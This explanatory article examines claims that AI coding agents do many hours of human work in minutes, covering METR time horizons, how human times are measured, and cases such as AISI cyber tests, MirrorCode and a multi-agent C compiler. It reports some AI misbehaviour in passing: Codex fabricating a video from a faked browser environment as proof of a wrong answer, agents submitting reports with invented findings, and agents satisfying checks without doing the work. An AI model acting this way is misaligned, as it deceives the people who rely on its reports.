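# When an AI model does twenty hours of human coding in twenty minutes: where such speedups hold and where they stop

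## What the twenty-hour, twenty-minute claim says

AI coding agents are programs in which a language model writes, runs and corrects software with little or no help from a person. On some tasks, an agent finishes in minutes what would take a skilled programmer many hours. People usually express this gap as a pair of times, such as twenty hours of human coding in twenty minutes, which is a sixtyfold speedup.

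Doing twenty hours of work in twenty minutes is a sixtyfold speedup. The figures are a round example and not the result of any one experiment, so the ratio needs testing. Similar claims circulate, often with bigger numbers. In January 2026 the AI engineer Rohan Paul wrote on X that, according to a principal engineer at Google, Claude Code (a coding agent from Anthropic) had "matched 1 year of team output in 1 hour". SlashGear's *Google Programmer Claims AI Solved A Problem* noted that Paul had the account secondhand. The engineer, Jaana Dogan, had written that "it generated what we built last year in an hour", but Outsource Accelerator reported that Dogan also explained that the output was a prototype and not a finished system. One person's working year is roughly 2,000 hours, so a literal reading of Paul's post gives a ratio of at least 2,000. The ratio for the prototype alone is unknown,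 because a team that spends a year on a system spends only part of that year on the first draft.

### What happens in a run

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. On its own, the model can only take in text and produce text. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It stores the model's notes, controls when the model continues, and gives it tools such as a terminal, an editor and a test runner.

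A run begins when the scaffold sends the model an instruction and a list of the available tools. In SWE-bench, a standard coding test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model receives a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that requests an action, such as searching the files for a function that the bug report mentions. The scaffold carries out the search and adds the output to the text so far. The model reads the longer text and replies with its next call, which might open a file, change some lines or run the tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the text too, and the model can use it in the next edit.

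The model may repeat this loop many times before it submits its work. A run can also end without a proper submission. In the evaluations behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems), each run has limits on time and on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Either way, the run leaves new or changed files, and nobody knows yet whether they are any good.

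### Two times and three speedups

Human time is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to do the task without AI. Run time is the clock time from the start of the model's attempt to its end. The run speedup is human time divided by run time, or 60 in the example. Human time counts only working hours, so twenty hours fill two and a half eight-hour days, while the model's twenty minutes are elapsed time and can be at any hour, including at night.

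The run speedup leaves out everything people do before and after the run. Delivered speedup is human time divided by all the time needed to get a usable result, including instructions, failed attempts, review and repair. If a developer spends half an hour writing instructions, waits an hour for two failed runs and a successful one, and then spends two and a half hours on review and repair, the whole job takes four hours and the speedup falls from sixty to five. Overall speedup is how much faster a whole project or organisation moves, including the work that AI does not speed up. If tasks of this kind fill a quarter of a project's hours, the project would move at most 1.33 times as fast, even if the agent did them instantly.

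Run speedup and delivered speedup also differ in real code. In METR (2025), reviewers examined fifteen changes that an agent had written for software projects and estimated how much human work each still needed before the project's maintainers could accept it. Even the changes that passed the human-written tests needed about 26 minutes of repair on average, on tasks that had taken the original maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. At those averages, repair takes a third of the original time, so the delivered speedup could not exceed about 3, however fast the agent worked. The sample was small and the models were those of 2025, so the 26 minutes may well be out of date, but any repair time that remains still limits the delivered speedup in the same way.

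A run speedup of 60 seems to be at the high end of the range, since METR reports that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. METR does not publish exact run times because they vary so much with the company serving the model and the agent's setup.

### What a twenty-hour time horizon means

People often confuse the run speedup with the time horizon, another figure in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon to express what a model can do in units that readers can picture. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%.

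To calculate it, METR's researchers first need a human time for every task in a large set, mostly from skilled people who attempted the tasks. An agent then tries each task several times (about eight in the original paper, six in METR's later evaluations), and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. The researchers fit a curve to the results:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and converts zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For longer tasks, the bracket is negative and the predicted chance drops, with β setting how steeply.

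This formula doesn't include run time. A model with a twenty-hour horizon might finish a twenty-hour task in twenty minutes or in an afternoon, and its horizon would be the same. In the questions and answers on its page, METR explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long agents can act autonomously. In AI Engineer's account of a talk by METR researcher Joel Becker, the horizon is "a success threshold, not a runtime". Some hard tasks take an agent days. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a run on MirrorCode, a test in which models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original source code.

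A twenty-hour horizon at 50% means that the model is expected to fail half of its attempts at twenty-hour tasks, and the failures are not spread evenly across tasks. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded in every attempt on about a third and failed in every attempt on another third. The outcome varied from run to run only on the rest.

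A success rate above 50% requires shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. If this ratio holds for newer models, a twenty-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to a horizon of 3 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours at 80%.

The estimates are also rough at this length. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, pointed out that there are few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for one model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added much longer tasks, and the best models can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish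 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Human hours are an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Twenty hours may be a fair estimate of the human labour a task would take and still be a poor guide to how hard the task is for a model.

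### What to ask of such a claim

The twenty hours may be a measured time, an expert's guess or another model's estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had a language model estimate the engineering hours behind finished code changes, for example. The figure also depends on who does the work. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the twenty hours were a contractor's, a maintainer at the same ratio would need about one to four hours, and the model's twenty-minute run would be about 3 to 12 times as fast as the maintainer.

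People normally report a twenty-minute run because it worked, so the claim needs to include the success rate. Suppose that a model succeeds in half of its attempts and that each attempt is independent. It then needs two runs on average, or forty minutes, and the speedup drops from 60 to 30, provided that someone can tell at once which run succeeded. The GPT-5 results suggest that attempts often don't work this way. On a third of those tasks, trying again would probably have taken more time and produced nothing.

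Success rates also vary widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported figures from OpenAI on research tasks that take people two to four hours. Agents finished 46% of them without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at three quarters of the complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of models after training. Near-certain success is hard to measure. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, almost none of them faulty.

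The claim also depends on how someone established that the result was right. Many programming tasks can be checked automatically, with a test or measurement that a computer runs, but an agent can sometimes satisfy the check without doing the work. METR searches its runs for such cases, both with software and by hand, and human reviewers rescore them where necessary. Outside a laboratory the check may be much weaker. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug into a program. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and, when Luu asked for proof, produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried the same thing by hand and found that the video came from an artificial browser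 environment set up to fake the bug. Timing the task only up to the video would have counted a wrong answer as a fast success. The next change Codex flagged was the right one, and Luu still considered the exercise a huge saving of time.

The claim's meaning also depends on how the task was chosen. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and to have clear criteria for success, which makes the comparison with humans fair but leaves out much of what programmers do. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the need to score results mechanically pushes benchmarks in general towards clear-cut tasks. By Naam's calculation, the horizons that benchmarks imply at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work. That figure depends on converting one capability index into hours, so it is less certain than the argument about selection,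 which holds whatever the exact factor is. The selection is even stronger when someone tries an agent on fifty jobs and writes about the best one.

Twenty hours of work may also not be a single task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or copies of a model could work on them in parallel. Similarly, twenty unrelated one-hour repairs add up to twenty human hours, but twenty agents could finish them together in twenty minutes with each working at only three times human speed. Twenty hours of debugging one complex system, where each fix exposes the next problem, can't be divided this way, so a single agent would have to work sixty times as fast as the person to finish in twenty minutes.

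## Recorded cases, with their times, costs and success rates

Published cases rarely include the human time, run time, cost and number of attempts, all of which are needed to support a claim like this. The closest match to the sixtyfold example comes from computer security.

### A twelve-hour challenge and a twenty-hour simulation

On April 30, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In one test, a reverse-engineering challenge, the model had to work out what a program does from the compiled file, without the source code. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes 22 seconds, at a cost of $1.73. A human security expert could spend about 12 hours on it, according to the Korean news site Digital Today, which would make the model about 70 times faster.

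The challenge was hard. It consisted of a program that imitates an invented processor and a second file, in an unknown format, with instructions for that processor. It came from a suite of 95 self-contained security tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

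The failures don't seem to have been on the longest tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* counts only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the researchers lifted the limit. The twelve-hour reverse-engineering challenge is presumably one of the six, and if so, the ten-minute run was not luck. The twelve-hour figure is less certain than the ten-minute one, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest.

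AISI also built a simulated company network of about twenty machines, where an agent has to carry out a 32-step attack from start to finish. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours. Some retellings set this estimate against GPT-5.5's ten minutes, which would make the speedup about 116, but the ten minutes come from a different test. The Decoder gave the first results for the 32-step attack as 2 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview. In later tests, AISI recorded 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-protected one.

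AISI plots progress through the simulation against tokens used, up to 100 million per attempt, rather than time, so the speedup of a run can't be calculated from the results. If attempts are independent, counting the time spent on failed ones would reduce a 60-fold speedup to 12-fold when 2 in 10 attempts succeed, and to 36-fold when 6 in 10 do.

### People and agents timed on the same tasks

Much lower ratios appear when researchers time people and agents on the same work. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on two reverse-engineering challenges with 48 people recorded on the same challenges in an earlier study. Both people and models could read the program through IDA Pro, a standard analysis tool, but couldn't run it. For each challenge, a solver could earn up to seven points for understanding how the program worked, and each model had five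 attempts.

Three of the nine models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, understood both programs about as well as the ten best people. On the first challenge, these models took 10.5 minutes on average and the people took 75.0, or 7.2 times as long. On the second, the models took 11.1 minutes and the people took 46.6, or 4.2 times as long.

Both challenges call for the same broad skill as AISI's, yet AISI's ratio is about ten times as high as the first and seventeen times as high as the second. The agents' run times are almost the same in all three cases, so the gap comes mainly from the human times, which are 12 hours for AISI's challenge and 75 and 47 minutes for the others. Some of that variation surely reflects real differences in the tasks. If an agent needs about ten minutes either way, the ratio grows with the time a person needs. On a task that a good analyst finishes in 47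 minutes, a ten-minute run is less than five times as fast.

Doria and colleagues ranked the 48 participants by points earned per unit of time and compared the agents with the top ten for each challenge. A comparison with the average participant would have favoured the agents more. The agents' times are also averages over fifteen runs on each challenge, whereas the 10 minutes 22 seconds is one run that AISI chose as an illustration.

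The comparison may favour the agents, because both programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, and those models may have seen them. The ratios could be even lower on unfamiliar programs of this size.

The agents also read the programs differently. On the first challenge, about 86% of the times that a typical top analyst opened a function (a named section of the program), it was one the analyst had already looked at. The figure for the three successful models was 8%. Both groups ended up seeing more than 90% of the functions, so the agents covered the same ground with far fewer return visits, probably because everything they had read was still in the text in front of them. Larger programs may not allow this. When the researchers converted 4,000 real programs back into readable code, the result overflowed even a context window of a million tokens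 for 39% of the Windows applications. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.)

Finishing quickly did not mean a run had succeeded. Seventeen of the runs scored zero, and in twelve of those the agent made at most two useful tool calls before submitting a complete report with invented findings.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports two more measured times, from a robotics experiment at Anthropic. In August 2025, people with help from an AI model took 181 minutes to get a four-legged robot through a set of tasks. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one of the tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds. The ratio is about 19, but the people in this comparison had AI help, and those without it were only about half as effective. The unfinished task, moving a ball back to its starting position, had also given people trouble.

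### Whole programs rebuilt in hours or days

Timing people is practical when a task takes an hour or two. For work that takes weeks, researchers have mostly relied on estimates, and Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* shows how wide these can be. The benchmark has 25 programs, which an agent must rebuild without their source code or internet access. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run but not open. Epoch AI checks each rebuilt program with hundreds or thousands of tests and keeps about a third of them hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the output has to match the original program's exactly.

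At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI thought that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The success rate is higher if each program is judged by the best run from any model. By that measure, 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had a perfect run and four more had a run above 99%, according to the MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark.

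The launch scores are for models that their makers have since replaced, and the test has become harder. Epoch AI now bases its leaderboard on the 15 medium and large programs. A model attempts each program in two programming languages, three times in each. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and take up to seven days. Scores under these rules are not comparable with the 56%.

The best-documented success is Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree, a set of tools for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week that is 80 to 680 hours, so the run was about 6 to 49 times faster and cost between 37 cents and about $3 for each hour of human work. Counting the weeks as calendar time, including nights and weekends, would give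 a speedup of 24 to 204 times.

The estimate is so wide because nobody timed a person. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, said that the human times are guesses not based on data. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for date annotations, so the task remains unsolved under MirrorCode's rule. That failure hardly matters for most purposes, and the success was repeatable, since both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages for $100 to $400 each.

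The Decoder reported that no model solved any of the largest programs, but the paper, as Clark quotes it, lists among the successes pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Both statements can be true if the rebuilt pkl was another near miss.

Models have probably seen much of this open-source code in training, which could make their results better than they would be on unfamiliar software. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that the models rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. It concluded that memorisation was not the main explanation for the results but could not rule out that it helped.

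At the other extreme, one run lasted 19 days (456 hours) and cost $2,600. By the definition of run speedup, the agent was faster than a person only if the person would have needed more than 456 working hours, or over eleven weeks at 40 hours a week. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the hardest programs at weeks to months of human work, so the speedup for this run could be below 1 or a little above it. The agent might still have finished on an earlier date than a person, who would work only about 109 hours in 19 days at the same weekly rate.

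### A compiler and a parser with no human time

Some of the best-known cases have a recorded run time but no estimate of how long the work would take a person, so the speedup can't be calculated. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for two weeks, wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can carry out. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

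Some parts of the compiler don't work well. It relies on GCC, the established free compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limits but didn't fully succeed, and new features often broke old ones. In Epoch AI's interview, Adamczewski's impression was that Carlini stopped more or less on gut feeling once progress seemed to stall. If so, two weeks is how long Carlini chose to continue, and a finished compiler would have taken longer.

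Carlini doesn't estimate how long a human would have taken, and says only that writing the compiler working alone would have cost far more than $20,000. The run took two weeks, or 336 hours, so a run speedup of 60 would mean that a human needed about 20,000 hours, or ten working years. The agents also had human help, as the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) indicates. Carlini worked mostly on the tests and other parts of the environment that kept the agents on course. At one point all sixteen agents were stuck on the same bug when compiling the Linux kernel and kept overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for faults in a different part.

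Carlini gave the same project to the whole series of Claude 4 models. In the earlier attempts, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

In a smaller job that took much less human effort, the programmer Simon Willison had an AI agent translate JustHTML, an existing parser for web pages, from Python into JavaScript. Such a parser turns the text of a page into a structure that other software can use. Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, reports that the translation took 4.5 hours, two initial prompts and a few very small follow-ups. The agent wrote about 9,000 lines of code while Willison bought and decorated a Christmas tree and watched a film. The result passes 9,200 tests from a public test suite for HTML parsers.

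Nobody seems to have timed a person on the same translation. The nearest figure is for the Python original, which took Emil Stenström a couple of months, according to Willison, writing as simonw in *How I wrote JustHTML, a Python-based HTML5 parser, using coding agents*. This is a poor substitute because Stenström was writing a new parser rather than translating one, already had coding agents to help, and may have spent only part of those months on it. A run speedup of 60 would require the translation to take a programmer 270 hours, or nearly seven full working weeks.

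### A year of work in an hour

The two times in Jaana Dogan's remark about Claude Code are for different jobs, so the remark does not supply the missing human time. The software was a system for coordinating several AI agents. In the posts that Willison (2026) quotes, Dogan wrote that people at Google had been trying to build such systems "since last year", that there were various options and that "not everyone is aligned". The Decoder (2026) also reported that Google had explored several approaches without reaching a consensus.

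Dogan gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description with no confidential details, and called the result a "toy version" built on top of existing ideas. It wasn't perfect, and Dogan was still working on it. The team had spent part of its time comparing designs and trying to agree on one, which nobody asked Claude Code to do. Some of the ideas in the description may also have come from the team's work, in which case Claude Code would have needed more than an hour without the team's year of work.

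The figure of a year is doubtful. Dogan was writing in the first days of January 2026, when "last year" could have meant any part of 2025, and the posts don't include the number of people or hours involved. The remark is better evidence about quality, because Dogan knew the problem well enough to judge the output. For the same reason, Dogan advised sceptics to test coding agents in a field where they are experts.

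### The cases side by side

| Case | Human time | Run time | Cost | Result | Run speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering challenge, GPT-5.5 | About 12 hours for an expert | 10 min 22 s | $1.73 | Solved; probably solved on every attempt | About 70 |
| 32-step network simulation | About 20 hours, estimated | — | — | GPT-5.5: 2, later 3, of 10 attempts; Mythos Preview: 3, later 6, of 10 | — |
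| Timed reverse engineering, first challenge | 75.0 min, measured, ten best people | 10.5 min, average | — | 3 of 9 models matched the people | 7.2 |
| Timed reverse engineering, second challenge | 46.6 min, measured, ten best people | 11.1 min, average | — | The same 3 of 9 models matched the people | 4.2 |
| Robot programming, Opus 4.7 | 181 min, measured, people with AI help | 9 min 35 s | — | All tasks but one | About 19 |
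| gotree, Opus 4.7 | 2 to 17 weeks, guessed | 14 hours | $251 | 2,000 of 2,001 tests in the best versions | 6 to 49 |
| Longest MirrorCode run | Weeks to months, guessed for the hardest programs | 19 days | $2,600 | — | Above 1 only if human time exceeds 456 hours |
| C compiler, sixteen agents | — | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | 99% on most test suites; several known gaps | — |
| Parser translation, GPT-5.2 | — | 4.5 hours | — | 9,200 tests passed | — |
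| Agent coordination system, Claude Code | Part or all of a year for a team, on a broader job | About 1 hour | — | Toy version | — |

The known ratios run from about 4 to about 70, and only AISI's reverse-engineering challenge is above 60. Where someone timed both the people and the agent, the ratios are 4, 7 and 19. Inflated estimates of human time could explain the higher ratios, but so could task length, since the timed tasks are also the short ones. Few researchers can pay skilled people to spend weeks on a task just for comparison.

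In four of the rows, the agent took roughly ten minutes to do work that took people between 47 minutes and 12 hours, so those four ratios differ almost entirely because the human times differ. A ratio of 60 or more requires a task that is long for a person but short for an agent, and some tasks are long for both. Rebuilding gotree would take a person much longer than the twelve-hour challenge, but it also took the agent 14 hours, so its ratio is probably lower.

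The table also overrepresents successes, because a failed run has no run speedup and so drops out of any list of ratios, even an honest one. Eight of the 25 MirrorCode programs never had a perfect run, and gotree, strictly speaking, must be one of them. Six of the nine models in the timed comparison did not match the best people on both challenges, and their times are left out of the 7.2 and 4.2 figures. AISI and Epoch AI publish their success rates alongside their best examples, but there is usually no such record for individual programmers.

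METR's figure for a much larger set of tasks is several times human speed, which is also closer to the 4-fold and 7-fold speedups that Doria and colleagues measured than to a 60-fold speedup.

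## How the human hours are established

The speedups in the recorded cases differ mostly because the human times differ, and a human time is much harder to measure than a model's run time. A computer can log when a model's run starts and ends. To time a person, researchers must find people with the right skills, pay them for hours or days of work, and decide how to treat those who fail. METR has timed people on well over a hundred tasks and published its procedure in detail.

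### How METR times people

METR hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST, a collection of self-contained software problems. According to Kwa and colleagues, contractors worked on these in the same computing environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than other contractors. The bonuses probably made contractors work faster than they would on an ordinary day, making the measured times a little short.

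People typically make about four attempts at each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's data. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. The geometric mean suits data that vary by ratios, where a person is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it. Kwa and colleagues found that people's times on a task roughly follow this pattern, and that the geometric mean predicts AI models' success better than the ordinary average does.

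Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, in 10, 20 and 40 hours, and the fourth gives up after 30. The geometric mean of the three successful times is the cube root of 8,000 (10 × 20 × 40), or 20 hours. Their ordinary average is 23.3 hours. For a twenty-minute run, the same work therefore gives a speedup of 60 with the geometric mean and 70 with the ordinary average.

The fourth person's 30 hours don't count. If that person would have needed 60 hours to finish, the geometric mean of all four times would be about 26 hours, and the speedup would be 79x.

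Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts partly because measuring how people's chance of success grows with time would take far more attempts than they could collect. They also thought that many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some contractors lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruptions. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

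Only 286 of about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks produced a usable success, and on the longer tasks the success rate was often below 50%. The people who succeed at such a task are probably faster than average, so the task looks shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues are therefore less confident in the times for long tasks, which they expect may be too low. They also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for the models, and got only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because the contractors had an incentive to quit.

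METR assigned a human time of eight hours to every task in RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks. That is how long contractors had to get the best score they could, not a measurement of how long they needed. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The contractors could use AI tools, so that score may be higher than people would have managed without them.

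### Newcomers and people who know the code

The contractors are skilled, but they are new to each task. They lack what METR calls context, which is knowledge that experienced employees use but that isn't in the instructions or common among outside experts. A programmer who has maintained a piece of software for years may remember a similar bug and know which file to open and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

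METR says its figures "likely overestimate" how long an expert would take, because professionals have much more context in their own jobs. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. METR's tasks need relatively little context, which limits the overestimate, but work inside a real codebase usually needs more.

The evidence that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers comes from just four issues in METR's own software. Maintainers fixed three in 5 minutes each and the fourth in 20. Contractors took 69, 81 and 93 minutes on those three and 113 minutes on the fourth, where their fix still needed changes before METR could accept it. Some contractors had to look up tools and statistical methods that the maintainers used routinely.

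These ratios may not apply to a twenty-hour task. The contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on each of the four issues, and the ratio was lowest on the longest issue. If getting to know the code takes roughly an hour and a half regardless of the job, a maintainer would need about 18.5 hours for work that takes a newcomer twenty, and a twenty-minute run would still be about 55 times as fast. If the ratios stay the same instead, the run would be only 3 to 12 times as fast. The true figure is probably in between, because a bigger job usually involves more unfamiliar code.

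Recordings of the contractors support the idea of a fixed overhead in time, at least for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular network connection.

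An agent is usually a newcomer too, so a newcomer's time is a reasonable measure of how hard the task is for it. On METR's own issues, the success rates of 2024 models fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue only required simple comments in ten files. Maintainers did it in under five minutes, a contractor took 93, and the models failed in about 30 attempts. But how much time an agent saves depends on who would otherwise have done the work, and in an established project that is often a maintainer.

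### Estimates in place of measurements

Some tasks have no usable human time, either because nobody has attempted them under timed conditions or because everyone who did failed. A METR researcher then estimates the time, sometimes after asking an expert. The estimate can draw on similar tasks that people have completed, or on quality-assurance runs, in which someone works through a task to check that it is possible. These runs don't follow the strict rules of the timed attempts.

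Estimates become more common as tasks get longer, because a long attempt costs more and is more likely to fail, so the same budget yields fewer times from successful attempts. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Commenting on abstractapplic (2025), *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, Thomas Kwa wrote that good tasks are very expensive to create and that METR had already spent over $150,000. In the same discussion, a METR author wrote that they wished they had timed attempts for all tasks, but would probably switch to a different approach before getting them.

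In the original paper, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) relied on estimated human times. METR (2026) then enlarged the set to 228 tasks, raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and revised the human time estimates of 26 existing tasks. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks without valid measured times in the enlarged set at 29%. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

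METR (2026) also measured how inaccurate both kinds of figure tend to be. For the timed attempts, a METR researcher compared different people's successful times on the same task. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, which the researcher approximated by the geometric mean. With that much noise, the mean of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time.

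To check the estimates, the researcher compared them with measured times for tasks that were estimated first and completed later under timed conditions. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. If the twenty hours are an estimate of this quality, the true time is probably between 5 and 80 hours, and the speedup between 15 and 240 times. Estimates for the longest tasks could be less accurate, because this check covers only tasks that someone finished while METR timed them.

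Errors of this kind also make the longest tasks look longer than they are. A task rated at twenty hours might take ten hours or forty. When METR published this analysis in March 2026, its set had some ten-hour tasks but none over 30 hours, so the rating was more likely to be too high than too low. When METR capped human times at eight hours, the 50% time horizons of recent models dropped by 10 to 15%. A statistical correction for the noise suggested a drop of about 30% for the best models, but the researcher could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% drop.

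The human times for long tasks may therefore be too short, because dropping failed attempts lowers them, or too long, because noise inflates the highest ones. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger for a task of about twenty hours.

For projects that take weeks or months, people without measurements sometimes use a language model's estimate. Even an expert's estimate can be as wide as the 2 to 17 weeks for gotree. It is also less clear what should count as the human time. Cotra points out that a month-long project is fairly easy to split into parts, so several people could finish it sooner than one. A colleague of Cotra's suggested that the calendar time a large team needs might be a better measure of such a project's difficulty. The two measures can give very different speedups. If one person needs 400 hours and a team of ten needs 80 hours of elapsed working time, an eight-hour run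 is 50 times as fast as the person but only 10 times as fast as the team.

### What changes when the human hours are wrong

On November 29, 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong published a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known. The reanalysis instead calculates how uncertainty in those times affects the models' time horizons and the doubling time, the period in which the best models' horizon doubles. It accounts for failed attempts, tasks with only a few timings, and tasks whose times METR estimated because no person succeeded.

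Random errors in the human times partly cancel out over many tasks, so including them widened the confidence intervals of the time horizons by only 14%. An error in the same direction on every task matters much more. ErnestScribbler found that such an error, if it were as large as the typical spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. How much of that rise to accept depends on why people failed, because the failure of a contractor who lacked the expertise is weak evidence of how long an expert would need.

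The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because the chance of success predicted by METR's formula depends only on the ratio between a model's horizon and the task's human time. If every human time is doubled, the same curve fits with every horizon doubled. A horizon that was four times an older model's is still four times as long, so the growth rate is the same.

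The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger contractors had worked on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If stronger contractors did work on them, the measured times for long tasks would be too short relative to the others. Recent models' horizons depend most on those long tasks, so the horizons would be too low, and progress would be faster than METR's trend suggests.

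An error in the growth rate affects forecasts far more than an error in the level. Using the trend from early 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving all time horizons would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

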